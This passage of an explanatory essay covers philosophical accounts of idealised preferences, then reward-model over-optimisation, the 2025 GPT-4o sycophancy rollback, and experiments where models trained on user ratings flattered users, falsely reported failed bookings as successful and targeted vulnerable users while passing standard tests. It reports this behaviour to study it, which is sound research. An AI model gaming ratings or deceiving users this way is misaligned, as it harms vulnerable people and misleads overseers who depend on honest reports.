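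Carlsmith listed the kinds of error that people hope idealisation will correct. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a robot that feels nothing. Betty is passionate about a cause and would drop it if she realised she was only trying to impress a friend. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Only Alfred is simply mistaken about the facts his plan depends on. To correct Betty or Harriet, we have to side with some of her attitudes against others.

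Full information would also be far more than a human brain can hold, so Carlsmith imagined a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This version shows him its ideal world, where patterns of light bounce between tiny machines and compute something he has no concept for. It compares this to happiness and to abstract jazz. When he asks whether the thing is conscious, it says that the closest short answer is no. He could create a world of happy puppies instead, but it warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

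A person can't tell whether his idealised self has discovered something valuable or has changed so much that its values are no longer human. He knows he would agree with that self if he became it, but this is true of anyone he could become, including someone who wanted to eat bricks after a blow to the head.

A smaller example raises the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her idealisation procedure includes reading every book, it will make her selfish. She may now call that brainwashing, but afterwards she will say that the novel opened her eyes.

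We might try to exclude any influence that would have worked whatever its message, such as a speaker who can persuade an audience of anything. Carlsmith thought this a useful sign but not a sufficient test. It would allow the novel, which works because of its content, but it would exclude people's attachment to whichever town they were raised in, which few of us would call brainwashing. Sobel's defence would allow the novel insofar as it gives an accurate picture of what selfish and generous lives are like. If the novel changes readers in some other way, the defence doesn't cover it, but a reader might find it very hard to tell which had happened.

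### Three ways to choose a procedure

The choice might rest on something that holds for everybody, whatever their attitudes. Full information is the most attractive candidate, because a fully informed person has learned everything there is to know about the world. Carlsmith was sympathetic but had several worries. Requiring full information forces knowledge on people who would rather not have it. It also seems odd to ask what an ant would value if it knew everything, or to consult a galaxy-sized mind that began as a dog before deciding whether to put the dog down. It is unclear why this kind of idealisation should have more authority for humans. The order in which a person learns things may also matter, as Railton had recognised.

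The most serious worry seems to be that facts don't settle conflicts between things a person wants for their own sake. Maya could know exactly how much pleasure a cake would give her and how alert she would be without it, and still not know how much of one to give up for the other. Philosophers often add conditions beyond knowing the facts, such as vivid imagination, empathy or calm. Each favours some outcomes over others, and Carlsmith asked why we should trust our calm judgments over our heated ones. He also considered borrowing standards of reasoning from science, where simple theories have often turned out to be true. But that record gives us no reason to prefer simple values if there is no independent truth about what to value. Without some appeal to the person, the choice of conditions looks arbitrary.

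We could appeal to Maya's actual attitudes instead. Calm would count because she trusts herself most when she is calm. This keeps the authority with her, but she may be as divided about procedures as she is about lunch. Carlsmith suggested that a person's choice of procedure could depend on the weather or on what they had for breakfast. Maya's choice could plausibly depend on breakfast, and if we asked which of her choices best represented her, her answer might depend on it too. In that case, her attitudes would not determine which procedure to use.

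This option also puts a person's views about procedures beyond criticism. Harriet's wish to be rid of her cruel desire is itself a desire, and we would need a reason to give it priority over the cruel one. If Maya's favourite method of reflection led her to stop caring about her father, she might reasonably take this as evidence against the method. Other people would choose methods that locked in their present beliefs and kept them permanently ignorant.

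The remaining option is to use the procedure that Maya would choose if she were idealised. But this is circular, because we need a procedure to find out what the idealised Maya would choose. Accepting any procedure that the resulting person would endorse is far too permissive, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might well be grateful for the brainwashing.

Adding more checks doesn't solve the problem. Carlsmith imagined ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten copies approving every step. He could always ask why not a hundred copies, a billion years, or another layer of approval. In ordinary life we stop checking when it takes too much time or effort, but that doesn't justify stopping a procedure that defines what is valuable, because a longer version might have reached a different answer.

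### Deciding whom to heed

These difficulties would matter much less if most reasonable procedures led to the same conclusions. They may, and Christiano's lookup table would allow a partial test, though nobody can predict the result. An investigator could look up what Maya would conclude after each of thousands of different courses of reading, conversation and experience, and see how far the conclusions agreed.

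Partial agreement among idealised selves would still be useful. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that many of his plausible idealised selves would want to eat bricks or torture cats. A person could then treat such desires as mistakes even if her idealised selves disagreed about much else.

Some people argue that we should bet on reflection leading everyone to the same conclusions, because we gain by following it if it does and lose nothing if it doesn't. A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that this is true only of people who have no firm values yet. If Maya is already sure she wants to stay near her father, and she defers to a procedure that sends her abroad, she has lost something she cares about.

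Carlsmith concluded that a person must partly decide which of her hypothetical selves to heed. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thought the friend was free to reject that self. If the friend would become cruel under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he can choose how to respond to it.

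He still uses imagined advisors. One is a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience, but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts it partly because he can understand it, and he trusts it less as he imagines it copying itself, building civilisations and altering its own mind. At some point, he thinks, deciding whether to keep deferring to it is more like creating his values than discovering them.

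This answer is persuasive to someone who fears that a hypothetical self has already settled the matter, but less helpful to someone who wants to know how to choose. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of how a choice can avoid being arbitrary when there is no standard for it to meet. His answer also limits what an investigator can do on Maya's behalf. When the decisions in the lookup table conflict, her actual decision would have an authority that they lack, but she has to make it first.

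### Doing without idealisation

Murphy raised the possibility that desire theories do not need idealised desires. He called a theory "Knowledge-Modified" if it lets better information change which desires count towards a person's well-being. If desire theories needed that feature, Sobel's and Rosati's objections to a fully informed self would threaten all of them. A theory that counted only actual desires would avoid those objections.

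The case for such a theory is that most apparent errors in people's desires are mistakes about how to get what they want. The person who reaches for the bleach wants to quench their thirst, and wants what is in the glass only because they expect it to do that. The underlying desire is sound, and drinking the bleach would frustrate it. The philosopher Chris Heathwood has defended a related view, on which satisfying an ill-informed desire can be good for a person in itself but bad overall, because it frustrates many of their other desires. Even the man who has never tried pineapple may not need a hypothetical desire for it, if he already wants to eat things he enjoys.

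Recent supporters of this approach include Regan Reitsma, whose criticisms Jurjako answers. Reitsma holds that any basic desire a person could satisfy gives them some reason to act, though other considerations may outweigh it. This view doesn't require choosing between a person's calm self and their hungry self, or working out what a vastly larger mind would want.

Enoch's complaint about Hubin also applies here, since the theory counts basic desires and ignores desires for means. The obvious reply is that people who want something only as a means don't care about it once it stops serving the end. That seems a good enough reason to ignore the desire for the glass.

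The approach is weakest at resolving conflicts between a person's desires, where idealisation was supposed to help most. Maya's craving for cake and her wish for less sugar are both actual desires, and neither rests on a mistake about means. If the stronger desire should take priority, the answer changes between morning and noon. An investigator would also have to find out which of her desires are basic, and her behaviour alone can't show that, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave.

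### A good that does not depend on wanting

On an objective view, some things, such as health and friendship, are good for a person whether or not they want them. Enoch's challenge then disappears, because idealised preferences could be a reliable guide to what is good for a person, as a well-kept watch is to the time. Better information and a clearer head would help Maya see what was already good for her.

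The objective view also handles some cases better than its rivals do. Carlsmith accepts that, on his subjectivist view, some perfectly consistent beings could want only to eat bricks, or be indifferent to their own future agony, without making any mistake. An objectivist can say that these beings are badly wrong about their own good.

Critics worry that such a good might have no connection with the person. Railton wanted an account on which a person's good could engage them, at least if they understood it. Jurjako similarly finds it hard to see why reasons for action should fit our particular lives so neatly if they are as independent of us as mathematical truths. In Sun's example, a son has a reason to call his mother when she is expecting the call but not when she is napping. An objectivist can accept that, because a fixed principle can give different results in different circumstances.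 Jurjako replied that the son's reason seems to come from caring about her, and that he might have had no reason to call if she had treated him terribly.

Sun is right that objectivists can accept that reasons depend on circumstances, which could include the son's feelings. The remaining disagreement is whether his caring ultimately explains the reason, and the example doesn't settle that.

The objective view has a different drawback for a model of Maya's preferences, because what would be good for her may not be what she wants. If health is good for her whether or not she wants it, a colleague who brings her salad might benefit her while ignoring what she wants. Someone could defend that choice, but not by claiming to have approximated her preferences.

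### Idealised preferences as evidence

Much of the trouble comes from using idealised preferences to define what a person wants. If we treat them only as evidence of it, the case of the watch becomes an argument in their favour. There is then a fact about what Maya wants, and we improve the conditions in which she judges so that she is more likely to get it right.

The choice of procedure also becomes easier, because no procedure needs to have the last word. Suppose an investigator starts out thinking that Maya is equally likely to want salad or cake. A month of reading about food gives the right verdict 80% of the time, and a week of vividly imagining both ways of eating gives it 70% of the time, whichever lunch she wants. If the two go wrong independently and both favour salad, the odds that she wants salad are

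(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 9.3,

which is a probability of about 90%. If the reading favours salad and the imagining favours cake, the odds are

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.7,

or about 63%. The investigator can use both verdicts without deciding which of them makes it true that she wants salad. If both had drawn on the same alarming book about sugar, however, their errors would not be independent, and their agreement would be worth less.

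More idealisation is then worthwhile only as long as it makes the verdict more reliable. The investigator might trust the verdict of Maya after a month of reading over that of a galaxy-sized Maya, because fewer things could have gone wrong in the idealisation. An investigator who suspected that the egoist novel changed people's wants could leave it out without proving that egoism was false.

People who hold the constituting view need evidence too. Nobody can give Maya full information, so they treat her month of reading as evidence of what she would want with it. In practice, they and their opponents could often run the same tests and disagree only about what the tests measure.

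We still need a way to arrive at the figures of 80% and 70%. Nobody can check a verdict against Maya's wants the way we can check a watch against other clocks, and the lookup table contains only more verdicts. An investigator could test each procedure on clear cases, like the bleach or the traveller on the wrong platform, and then trust the most successful ones on harder questions. This is sensible, but it assumes that a procedure that is right about bleach will also be right about cake. It also relies on cases that are clear only because we already share normative assumptions about them.

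There must also be a fact about what Maya wants for the evidence to bear on. If she has never settled how much enjoyment she would give up for less sugar, a 63% probability that she wants salad may not describe any actual want of hers. She could still treat the two verdicts as advice, as Carlsmith treats his ghost, and make up her mind. But a colleague who had to order for her before she decided would have no fact about her wants to settle the choice.

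## How errors grow when a system acts on the model

Suppose Maya knows what she wants for lunch, and a model approximates it fairly well. The model's errors don't affect her until someone acts on its scores. A system that picks the highest-scoring option will tend to pick one the model overrates, because an error in an option's favour raises its score just as real value does. How accurate the model needs to be therefore depends on how many options the system searches and how large the model's worst errors are.

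### Picking the highest score

An app scores every dish that restaurants near Maya's office can deliver. Let V be a dish's true value to her, X the model's error and S = V + X the score. If V and X are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero, the average true value of a dish with score s is

E[V | S = s] = s × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives a more general version of this formula. When the two variances are equal, the fraction is a half, so a dish that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The app overrates the dishes it picks, but dishes with higher scores are still better on average, so Maya gains from a longer menu.

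Rare, very large errors have a different effect. Suppose a second model scores 999 out of every 1,000 dishes exactly right, but a data-entry mistake adds between 100 and 1,000 points to the remaining dish's score. The table shows the average true value of the dish that each model ranks first, if true values have a standard deviation of 1.

| Dishes on the menu | Value of the best dish | Dish chosen when errors are normal | Dish chosen when errors are rare but huge |
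|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

On random pairs of dishes, the first model ranks 75% of pairs correctly and the second 99.9%. Choosing a model by that test would therefore favor the second, even though it does no better than picking a dish at random from the longest menu. It fails there because mis-scored dishes collect at the top of a long list.

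*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for *heavy-tailed* errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential decay. (The data-entry mistakes have an upper limit, so they aren't strictly heavy-tailed, but they act in much the same way on menus of these sizes.) Suppose that V and X are independent, that X meets a slightly stronger version of the heavy-tail condition, and that extreme values of V are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors. If we keep only the options that score above a threshold, their average true value falls back to the average of all options as the threshold rises without limit. If extreme errors are rare enough instead, and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the options we keep grows without limit.

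Both results assume independence, which Kwa and colleagues think doesn't hold in real systems. For example, if an app overrates sweet dishes, its errors depend on the dish, and a search for high scores will find more and more overrated dishes.

### When the model leaves something out

Suppose an assistant plans Maya's ten free hours each week. She cares about exercise and time with her father, and the value of a week to her is the number of hours she exercises multiplied by the number she spends with him. She now exercises for 2 hours and sees him for 8, which gives a value of 16. She tells the assistant to increase her exercise and doesn't mention her father.

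At first this helps, and a week with 5 hours of each is worth 25. But the assistant keeps adding exercise because its objective counts nothing else. The week's value falls to 9 at 9 hours of exercise and to zero at 10.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this pattern is very general. In its model, the world has L attributes, and the person always wants more of each, but the system's objective depends on fewer than L of them. The system will eventually push the value the person gets below any given level, however low, if the following conditions hold.

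- The attributes compete for limited resources, so the system can't raise one for ever without lowering another.
- Those trades eventually cost the person more than they bring. Formally, the set of achievable states worth at least u is closed and bounded, for every u.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.
- The objective stays the same, and the system keeps going until it gets as close as possible to the highest score.

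The second condition holds, for instance, if each attribute contributes separately to value and to resource use, each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the value added per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute increases.

The result applies to any incomplete objective, even one that omits a single attribute out of a thousand, so it is alarming for anyone who hopes to write down most of what a person wants. The third condition limits the damage in Maya's case. She can't see her father for fewer than zero hours, so she can lose at most the 16 hours she started with. The theorem doesn't establish whether the other things people care about have such floors, or how bad life is at the floor.

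A learned objective can also include too much, such as things a person values only as a means to something else. Maya may rate a full fridge highly because it leads to good dinners. A system that treated a full fridge as good in itself might keep it full by never cooking anything. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, using a constructed example, that even slightly confusing means with ends can cause severe misalignment. The example doesn't show that such cases are common.

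### Experiments on over-optimisation

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues tested this on language models in 2022. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they replaced the human judges with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, used those to improve a language model's answers, and checked how the gold model scored the results.

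In one method, *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the original model's by *KL divergence*. For two distributions P and Q over answers x, this is

KL = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)],

and for best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

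R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The score rises until d reaches α/2β, then falls, and is back where it started at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with log d in place of the second d.

Independent, normally distributed errors could not have made the gold score fall. With such errors, it would have kept rising, though more slowly than the small model's score. The small reward models' errors must therefore have become worse as the search went further from familiar answers.

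Larger reward models and more data raised the peak gold score, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than the researchers expected. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same problem occurs in methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, and that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

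In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data. In their theory it grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the system may use. They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M fitted the peak scores well, and far better than M or its square root did. Plain log M fitted almost as well, and slightly better in some tests with noisy comparisons, so the exact formula is uncertain.

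Either way, returns on data diminish very quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons.

All these experiments measure how well one model approximates another. Human judges who see only part of what happened, or whose answers change with their mood, would add errors that no gold model contains. Aouad and colleagues list testing with human preferences as one of the next steps.

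### When users supply the score

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more flattering. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

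Before release, the update's results on the standard tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process and trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions. It completed the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

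OpenAI presented this as an early assessment. Because it had changed several things at once, we can't tell how much the ratings contributed. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, which seems the right lesson. A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up may have enjoyed it, and the rating records that accurately, but it is a poor guide to whether the user wanted a model that flatters them.

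For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users who wanted therapy, travel bookings, advice or political opinions. Within a few rounds, the models were encouraging drug use, telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and agreeing with extreme views.

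In one experiment, only 2% of the therapy users would reward harmful encouragement with high ratings. Their descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The trained model picked up on such cues, encouraged these users' harmful habits and gave everyone else sensible advice. The search for high ratings found these vulnerable users even though they were rare, just as a search for high scores finds the mis-scored dishes.

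Behaviour like this is hard to catch. If 2% of conversations are harmful, an inspector who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing no harmful ones. The model that targeted 2% of users also scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

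No real users took part, and the researchers admit that their advice scenario was unrealistic. They argue that this matters less because a small minority of exploitable users is enough to produce the effect. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on ratings from real people led models to mislead evaluators about whether answers were correct. The exact rates in the simulations are a poor guide to real chatbots, but the incentive the simulations demonstrate doesn't depend on those rates.

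### Treating an instruction as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system should treat a stated objective as evidence of what its author wants. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't mention lava because there is none where she tests the robot. If the robot took her objective literally, it might later drive through lava.

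Their method assumes that people choose objectives that work well where they expect the system to operate:

P(stated objective | true objective) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces there).

This applies the same idea of noisy rationality to writing an objective instead of choosing a lunch. The system then uses Bayes' rule to infer what objectives Alice might have had.

Suppose Maya sets up her lunch app in a canteen that never serves peanuts, and tells it to consider only taste and sugar. That instruction would work equally well there whether or not she was allergic to peanuts, so if the app began by treating an allergy as 50% likely, it should still do so. When she moves to a canteen with a peanut stew, the stew is worth 3 to her if she has no allergy and −100 if she has one, an average of −48.5. The salad is worth 2 either way, so the app should order the salad or ask her.

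In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, robots that combined this reasoning with risk aversion avoided lava, even when the designer had given them no category for it and they had to rely on raw sensor readings.

The method fails if the true objective is not among those the system considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up, assumes only that the system has a prior distribution over some space of possible true objectives and can update it. But if an objective starts with a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. Suppose Maya cares most about eating with a friend, but the app considers only objectives about food. The app might then recommend delivery to her desk under every objective it considers.

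The app's uncertainty would not lead it to ask her. If it could learn the true objective by asking, the expected benefit would be

E[max R(a)] − max E[R(a)],

where both maximums run over the actions a, and the averages run over the objectives R that it considers possible. If delivery is best under every one of them, the two terms are equal and asking has no value. More evidence would only make the app settle on whichever wrong objective fits best, much as the investigator who pooled Maya's lunches became certain of a preference she showed in neither setting.

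The obvious fix is to consider more objectives, but not every possible one, because the list would then include the opposite of each objective and no action would be safe under all of them. The system could also check for signs that nothing on the list fits. If Maya kept cancelling her deliveries at noon, the app could treat this as a sign that the right objective was missing. This check would not catch a wrong objective that predicted her behaviour well.

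### Searching less hard

A simpler remedy is for the app to order at random from the 100 highest-scoring dishes instead of always ordering the top one. On the menu of 10,000 dishes with rare but huge errors, about 10 of these 100 would be data-entry mistakes, worth 0 on average, but the other 90 would be among the best on the menu. The average value would be about 2.4, compared with 0 for the top-scoring dish. That is a large improvement for lunch, but it would not justify the risk if one of the mistakes could poison her.

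Developers of language models often limit the search by penalizing KL divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked much like stopping the training early and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. They warned that the result might depend heavily on their settings.

Kwa and colleagues showed that a limit on KL divergence can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose one answer in a million contains a glitch that raises its score by 1,000 without making it any better. If training raises the glitch's frequency to one in 100, the average score rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.08. Choosing the better of two answers, the mildest useful selection, produces a divergence of 0.19. A limit between these two values would rule out that selection but still allow the glitch.

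Real reward models may not have glitches like this. Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available ones, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. The best answer they found by deliberate search was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added about 13 units of divergence, and it would have raised the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about those two models, but light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors, and later reward models could be different.

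Someone also has to decide how far to optimize the system against the model. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This is useful when the comparisons are right on average. If they consistently favour flattery, the budget limits how much flattery the system can add, but the rule raises that limit as more comparisons are collected.

### Checking as the system goes

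Maya could also correct the assistant's objective as her weeks change. When she spends 2 hours exercising and 8 with her father, an extra hour of exercise adds about 8 to the value of her week, and an hour less with her father subtracts about 2. The two effects become equal at 5 hours each. If she reviews her schedule often and stops the assistant at that point, she gets the best possible week even though the objective doesn't include time with her father.

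Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that reviews in which a person names the attributes a system should count can guarantee improvement under three conditions. The person must always name the attributes that matter most to her at that point. The system must waste nothing, reducing an omitted attribute only to increase one it counts. It must also change the world only slightly between reviews. If the system may waste resources, the only way to guarantee that it does no harm is to switch it off immediately.

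They also considered a system that holds every omitted attribute fixed. This is safe, but in Maya's case it would keep her visits at 8 hours and leave no time for more exercise. A designer would also need to know which attributes were omitted, or find a way to protect them without a list. In their model, combining this restriction with regular reviews reaches the best state, because the person can choose which attributes to trade at each step.

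All this depends on the person noticing what has happened and giving an answer that the system hasn't shaped. OpenAI had plenty of user feedback in April 2025, and Williams and colleagues' simulated users rated every conversation. Neither gave much protection, because the systems could get approval for responses that didn't deserve it. Maya's reviews would be more useful if she checked a diary or talked to her father instead of relying on the assistant's summary.

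### Ambitious and narrow value learning

Christiano suggested that a system could also reduce the stakes by learning less. His *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, hosted on Arbital, describes two ends of a spectrum. An *ambitious* system learns a person's preferences about very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing her goals after her death, and over months and years it might act quite differently from how she would have acted. A *narrow* system learns the smaller goals she is already pursuing, such as arranging an appointment.

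A narrow assistant that orders Maya's salad has to know that she wants it by one o'clock and wouldn't pay £50 for it, but it doesn't have to know what she wants from life. Christiano thought that people with such assistants might form and carry out very sophisticated plans, so help with short-term goals could be enough. In *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, he concluded that researchers had been too quick to dismiss the narrow approach, and he expected it to make even superintelligent systems much easier to control.

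*What is narrow value learning?* uses the term differently, to mean learning to behave as people want within one domain, without expecting the behaviour to carry over to new circumstances. Copying a good driver is an example. On this definition, the ambitious approach is particularly hard because people have not yet worked out how they would judge situations nobody has faced.

The two definitions cover different risks. A system that stays within a familiar domain avoids the strange options where a model's errors are likely to be largest, but a system with a small goal may still choose them. If it optimised without limit for getting Maya her salad at one o'clock, it might cancel her meeting or buy the restaurant, because the goal doesn't account for these side effects. Narrow learning therefore also needs limits on how hard the system optimises.

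A narrow assistant also leaves Maya to judge whether her requests are mistakes. If she asks for cake while looking at the tray, it will bring her some either way. Christiano posed the easy goal inference problem for systems meant to make better decisions than people do, and a narrow assistant avoids the problem mainly by leaving those decisions to her. That seems a good trade for most of what people would ask an assistant to do.

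### Disastrous or merely costly

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that errors about what people want could be disastrous. Their argument concerns fixed objectives that score only outcomes, and systems skilled enough to find the highest-scoring outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between what two robots would achieve. One robot moves at random, so it will fall over and lie there. The other is superintelligent and pursues a random objective, so it may rearrange the world into something nobody would want.

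Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a designer would need to supply an impractically large amount of information to avoid catastrophe. For comparison, the answers to 100,000 yes-or-no questions contain at most 100,000 bits. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capability by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results. They accept that most known cases of systems exploiting flawed objectives have been harmless.

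They assume that almost all possible outcomes are nearly worthless to us, that the system can reach a vast range of them, and that nobody changes the objective or stops the system in time. The first assumption is plausible because many things must be right at once for a world to suit people, but the assumption that nobody intervenes in time is easier to dispute.

There is also a case that errors do only limited harm. If extreme errors are rare enough and independent of value, stronger selection continues to help. Gao and colleagues' scores declined gradually and predictably, so a developer who checked could have stopped near the peak. OpenAI noticed the flattery and began to reverse the update within days. Hong and colleagues' result about nearly correct error models also supports this view. People who hold it assume that the system stays close to behaviour that people have tested, that its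 worst errors are modest, and that someone will notice harm in time to undo it.

Much of the evidence on each side is compatible with the evidence on the other. The theorem does not imply that a limited system with a slightly wrong objective must cause a catastrophe, and a model that picks among a few familiar lunches can be quite inaccurate and still be useful. But the language models that Gao and colleagues trained in 2022 were far too weak to show what happens when a system can search almost every possible outcome. The gradual failure in their results gives little reason to expect that stronger systems would fail as gradually.

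Whether a mistake can be corrected seems to matter more than how large it is at first. If the app orders Maya the wrong lunch, she can tell it so and have something else tomorrow. If an assistant persuades her to take the job abroad and her father dies while she is away, correcting the model won't give her back the time she could have spent with him.
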